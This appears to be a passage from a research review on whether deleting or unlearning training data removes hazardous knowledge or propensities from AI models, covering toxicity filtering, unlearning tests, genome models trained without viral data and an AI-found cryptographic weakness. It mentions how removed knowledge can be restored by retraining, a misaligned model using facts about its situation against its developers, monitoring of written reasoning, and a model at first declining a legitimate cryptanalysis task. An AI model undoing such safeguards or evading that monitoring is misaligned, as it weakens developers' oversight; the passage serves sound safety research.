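The table gives rough answers for five categories. "Measured" means researchers compared models trained with and without such text, always using small models or harmless stand-ins. "Argued" means the entry rests on reasoning.

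| Category | Independent sources | Follows from what is kept? | Fact or skill | Can a user supply it? | What deletion does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare technical specifics | Few | Seldom | Fact | Only with the right source | Removes most of it | Measured |
| Textbook science | Very many | Partly | Both | Yes | Removes it if nearly all the text goes | Measured |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Few in writing | Partly | Mostly skill | In part | Probably weakens it | Argued |
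| Software exploitation | Many | Largely | Mostly skill | In part | Probably leaves most of it | Argued |
| Propensities such as toxicity | Very many | Largely | Neither | Yes, with examples | Reduces it, but can make later control harder | Measured |

The evidence that deletion works is strongest for rare, specific facts. The filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained did no better than chance on specialist questions when the answer options were hidden. Rathi and Radford showed with medicine that deletion also works on textbook science, but a model without medical knowledge can't help patients.

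The entry on laboratory troubleshooting is a guess. When an experiment fails, an experienced researcher uses both specific facts, such as what a certain bad result usually means, and general habits of diagnosis. A filter could remove many of the facts, but a model also learns to diagnose problems from repair manuals and programming forums. Some practical knowledge isn't in any document, so a model can't learn it from text even without a filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models only with knowledge questions. A troubleshooting test on matched models would be more informative, but models of that size would probably do badly with or without the filter.

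Software exploitation also mixes facts and skill. A published flaw in a particular program is a fact that a filter could remove, although a user could paste the public notice into the prompt. Finding new flaws is a skill that depends on reading code closely, and programmers need to know how unsafe code fails in order to write safe code. According to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software that Anthropic's researchers tried. If nobody had reported a flaw before, the training data contained no description of it for a filter to remove.

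### Precise knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities because their results seemed to conflict with two other studies. Their filter gave lasting protection against specialist biology. In the other two studies, which filtered out toxic or other harmful text, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones after safety training.

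In one of these, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step.

Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text but were also better at distinguishing toxic statements from harmless ones. Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting each model's internal activity away from toxicity while it wrote. With steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained on none, although toxicity rose again when the share of 4chan text became too large.

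Their explanation is about how a network represents concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal activity, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As Li and colleagues added data about them, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with the one for, say, anger, and steering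 away from toxicity then damages its ability to write about anger. More toxic text gives the model a more distinct direction to steer along.

The models trained on more 4chan text also trained on more text overall. This could partly explain why they were better at judging toxic statements, but it hardly explains why they were more toxic than the others before steering and less toxic afterwards.

In the other study, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered 600 billion tokens but worried that simply excluding harmful text would leave gaps in the model's knowledge. They therefore had a language model rewrite harmful pages as lessons or conversations that explain the harm. They also added examples of refusals, articles on ethics, and a marker for harmful passages, which a program can use to steer the model away from such text. Together, these measures reduced the success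 rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent.

That figure does not show how much filtering contributed. O'Brien and colleagues tested several of these models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones. Prompts filled with examples of harmful answers still worked on the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that filtering training data can be a robust safeguard against knowledge that is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, such as scientific or engineering facts. They don't expect it to be a robust safeguard against propensities, such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests, because these don't require precise knowledge.

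The distinction is plausible, but it came after the results, and nobody designed these studies to test it. The studies also differ in model size, filters, later training and attacks. A fair test would remove a dangerous subject from one copy of the training data and toxic text from another, train a model on each, then give both models the same safety training and attack them in the same way.

The condition about a small subset of documents also seems too strict, since filtering worked on medicine, which spans many documents. Whether a filter can recognise the text may matter more. A cruel remark, for example, may be hard to recognise because it can consist entirely of ordinary words.

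Deleting training data can still change a model's propensities. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on less toxic text produced a less toxic model, but only until the researchers tried to control it. A developer who plans to release a model without further safety training might reasonably filter out toxic text. But most developers do train their models further, and a model that recognises abuse may then be easier to keep from writing it.

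### The case for deleting memorized facts

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a 2024 post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Fabien Roger argued for deletion as a defence against some kinds of misuse. If people fear that a model will help with bioweapons because it has memorized the relevant information, deleting that information removes the concern.

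Roger and Aghyad Deeb also developed a test of whether facts have really left a model's weights:

1. Choose facts that don't help anyone to guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on some of the facts.
4. Ask about the others.

Retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts can't bring back the others if they are gone, but it may lead the model to answer again if it was only suppressing them. When the model had learned the facts in ordinary pretraining, none of the unlearning methods came close to halving its accuracy on the remaining facts after this retraining. But invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning, seemed to disappear in a corrected version of the experiment. Benchmarks built from freshly added facts may therefore make unlearning methods look better than they are.

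The test needs independent facts, so Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from one of their datasets. Training on one such question can improve the answer to another, so a higher score would not show that the model had kept anything.

Roger nevertheless thinks that removing information could disable most skills too. A model can't write Python without knowing its syntax, and he doubted that the models of 2024 could reinvent recursion, in which a function calls itself. Cook and colleagues' experiment with invented functions supports this view for a procedure that only one document teaches. The experiment is weaker evidence for skills such as exploiting software, which mostly require the same information that ordinary programmers need.

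Roger sorts information by how hard it would be for a model to rediscover. Biology, especially virology, would be very hard to rediscover even for a model that reasons well without writing anything down. So would most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it, which a misaligned model could use against its developers. Known classes of software flaws and known persuasion strategies are easier to rediscover with enough thinking time. He would still remove them from most models, provided that developers monitor the written reasoning, where attempts at rediscovery might show up. That benefit disappears if the model can rediscover them without writing down its reasoning.

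Whether deletion removes hazardous knowledge from a model depends partly on whether reasoning alone could reach that knowledge. Reasoning cannot reveal who works at a company or how an untested organism behaves, because those facts depend on observation. But someone can deduce a class of software flaw from documentation, because it follows from how computers work.

Roger also names two problems that removal can't solve. First, people can misuse knowledge that the developer wants the model to have. The knowledge a model needs to help students with hacking competitions will also help a criminal. Second, the model can rediscover information or receive it in its prompt, and Roger expects this problem to grow as models become more powerful.

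### Capabilities built from dual-use parts

Barez and colleagues are more pessimistic because they expect models to rebuild deleted capabilities from harmless knowledge. If every piece of knowledge behind a harmful task also has a good use, deletion can't prevent such rebuilding without making the model worse at legitimate work.

Such dual-use knowledge is common. The biology that helps a doctor choose a treatment could also help someone cause harm. Comforting a person in a crisis and manipulating them both require understanding what makes people vulnerable. Even the ability to follow instructions accurately is useful to people whatever their aims.

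But the argument holds only if every piece is dual-use or replaceable. Suppose a task has ten steps and a person using a model succeeds at each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of completing the task is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. If deletion reduces the chance of success at one step to 0.1, the total falls to about 4 per cent, even though the model retains everything needed for the other nine. A developer who can find and delete one rare, essential fact may therefore be able to keep the dual-use material.

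Barez and colleagues' best reply is that a model that loses one route to a harmful result may find another. If an alternative to the missing step works 60 per cent of the time, the chance of completing the task rises again to about 23 per cent. The user might also find the missing fact and put it in the prompt. The percentages are invented, and real steps are rarely independent, but the example shows that the dispute is about how many bottlenecks a task has and how hard they are to get around.

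How much hazardous knowledge deletion can remove probably differs between fields. In software, most of the parts of that knowledge are ordinary programming knowledge, so the dual-use argument is strong. In biology, the filtered models lacked many specialist facts but kept their general abilities, which suggests that some of the parts can be separated from those abilities. However, no experiment has shown that a model without those facts gives less practical help with a complete task.

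### A genome model trained without some viruses

Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. As a precaution, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. The boundary of this forget set is unusually clear because databases record which organism or virus a sequence comes from, whereas web pages aren't labeled by how dangerous they are.

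Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, assessed this precaution with a set of tests called BioRiskEval. They found that the model had some information relevant to the excluded viruses even though it had not trained on their genomes. On one kind of prediction, it could do about as well as ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter. Later training also restored some of what the filter had removed, and the improvement carried over readily between close relatives but much less between distant ones.

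Wei and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on filtering alone, not that it is useless. They describe the model's abilities as modest and not easy to exploit.

These results can't show how much the exclusion achieved, because there was no version of Evo 2 trained on the same data plus the missing viruses. The comparison with ESM 2 is a weak substitute. ESM 2 is a different kind of model and does relatively badly on viral proteins for a protein model, so matching it is not very impressive. The remaining signal might come from viruses that stayed in the data or from general patterns in biology.

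Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of the same design as ESM-2 both with and without viral proteins in the training data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Viral proteins made up less than 5 per cent of the unfiltered data.

One test measured how well a model ranked the effects of mutations, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 means no relation. The table shows how much the score improved from the smallest model to the largest.

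| | Trained with viral proteins | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Score gained on viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Score gained on other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models made about 36 per cent of the normal progress on viral proteins and essentially all of it on other proteins. The viral figure is uncertain (95 per cent interval: 13 to 60 per cent), and each model came from a single training run. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments on medicine, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster.

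The loss was also narrow. In the largest model, a single viral family accounted for most of the decline on the mutation test, and it was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a decline. When they removed only some groups of viruses, performance fell mostly on the families they had removed. The models seem to have learned each family largely from its own sequences, which should make it easier to delete a precisely defined category.

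Someone with the withheld sequences could undo most of the protection. Further training on them restored nearly all the lost performance with a modest amount of compute, although larger models needed more. Further training on permitted data also recovered part of the loss, but the same training improved an unfiltered model more.

The sequences in this experiment are mostly public, so a user can supply them. Data on a hazardous subject may be harder to get if it is text that somebody has to find and judge. O'Brien and colleagues note that even the harmless WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suspect that getting good data, more than paying for computation, could become the main obstacle to undoing a filter.

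*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 genome models on viral tasks, including assigning a virus to its family. Models trained on a wide range of viruses generally did better than much larger models that were not. In one experiment, a network with 436,000 parameters, trained on human, other cellular and viral sequences, averaged 39 out of 100 on the classification tasks, while a larger model of the same type trained without viral sequences averaged 23.

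Two results don't fit this pattern. In some tasks, the largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, matched or beat models trained on many viruses. AIDO.DNA, whose training data contained no viral genomes, scored 70 at classifying viruses from genera missing from the benchmark's training examples, while the best model scored 76. Ye and colleagues suggest that AIDO.DNA learned about viruses from the remnants of viral DNA in the genomes of their hosts. If so, the remnants had the same effect as the French phrases in GPT-2's English web pages, and a filter that removes only viral genomes would leave them in.

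Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation by removing the remnants and retraining. The benchmark also trains a small classifier on labelled viral sequences before testing each model, so the classifier can learn much of the task from those sequences. A simple network without pretraining scored 66 on the same task, only four points below AIDO.DNA. AIDO.DNA's score is therefore weak evidence that the model retained much knowledge of viruses despite their exclusion from its training data.

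### A weakness that no document described

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a previously unknown weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use digital signatures to check that a message or website is authentic. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), researchers at the university helped develop HAWK as part of an international team. The team designed it to resist attacks by future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but nobody had deployed it.

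The discovery took about 60 hours of work and $100,000 in usage costs. It reduced the estimated effort of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

No training document contained this result, so no developer could have deleted it. If the forget set consists of every document that describes the weakness, it is empty, so the retained data are the full data and the difference $s(D) - s(R)$ is zero. Deletion could only have worked by removing knowledge that led to the discovery.

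Much of that knowledge was already in print. Earlier research had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure could attack the scheme, but had left open whether one could be found. The model found one. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applied known tools more thoroughly. In this sense the weakness followed from the retained data, although the experts who reviewed HAWK had not noticed the weakness.

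A developer could try to prevent such discoveries by deleting all cryptography from the training data. The resulting model would presumably have been much worse at this task without help. But the AI agents that found the weakness had access to published cryptographic papers and began by reviewing the literature extensively. A filtered model with the same access could have read those papers too.

It's unclear how much that would have helped. The filtered biology models could use a short abstract in their prompt, but learning a research field from its papers is much harder. The human supervisor can't have supplied much of the expertise, since they had a background in theoretical computer science, didn't specialize in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on managing the project. The expertise must have come from the model's training, the papers or both, and nobody has repeated the work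 with a filtered model to find out which.

To be reasonably sure of preventing the discovery, a developer would probably have to delete cryptography from the training data, block the model's access to its literature, and remove much of the underlying mathematics, which has many uses outside cryptography. A strong enough model might also work out parts of the field itself, as people once did.

Knowledge of a field can also hinder a model. In a second project, Anthropic's researchers asked the model to improve attacks on a weakened form of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. At first it didn't attempt the task, treating AES as too well studied for anyone to find something new. After some encouragement, it made the best known attack on the weakened form 200 to 800 times faster, though this doesn't threaten the full cipher. The model had presumably learned from its training data to treat AES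 as a hopeless target, so deleting cryptography from that data would have removed some discouragement along with the useful techniques.

Much of the harm from such a deletion would fall on defenders. Public review is meant to find weaknesses before people depend on a scheme, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before announcing it. The same blog post argues that this is a very good time for AI to become skilled at such work, because the world is replacing its older public-key methods and can still test the candidates. A model without knowledge of cryptography couldn't help test them or design stronger schemes. If only one developer deleted the field from its training data, attackers could still use another company's model.

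One compromise is to make two versions of a model. *Deep Ignorance* suggests keeping sensitive documents in a database that a filtered model can search only when working for trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that concentrates knowledge of a subject in a chosen part of the weights. The developer can keep the complete model for trusted users, such as vetted cryptographers, and release a version without that part. In experiments, the method removed knowledge of Spanish or biology from models too small to usefully test for dangerous capabilities. Even if the method works at full scale, the released version could probably still use information in its prompt.

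The HAWK case is less worrying for experimental fields than for mathematics. A computer can search for a mathematical weakness and check it by running the attack on a small version of the scheme. In biology, reasoning can suggest what might happen, but someone usually has to run an experiment to find out. Deleting facts that depend on observation should therefore remain effective longer than deleting results a model can derive. A model that can direct laboratory work, or find patterns in published data nobody has analysed, would reduce this advantage.
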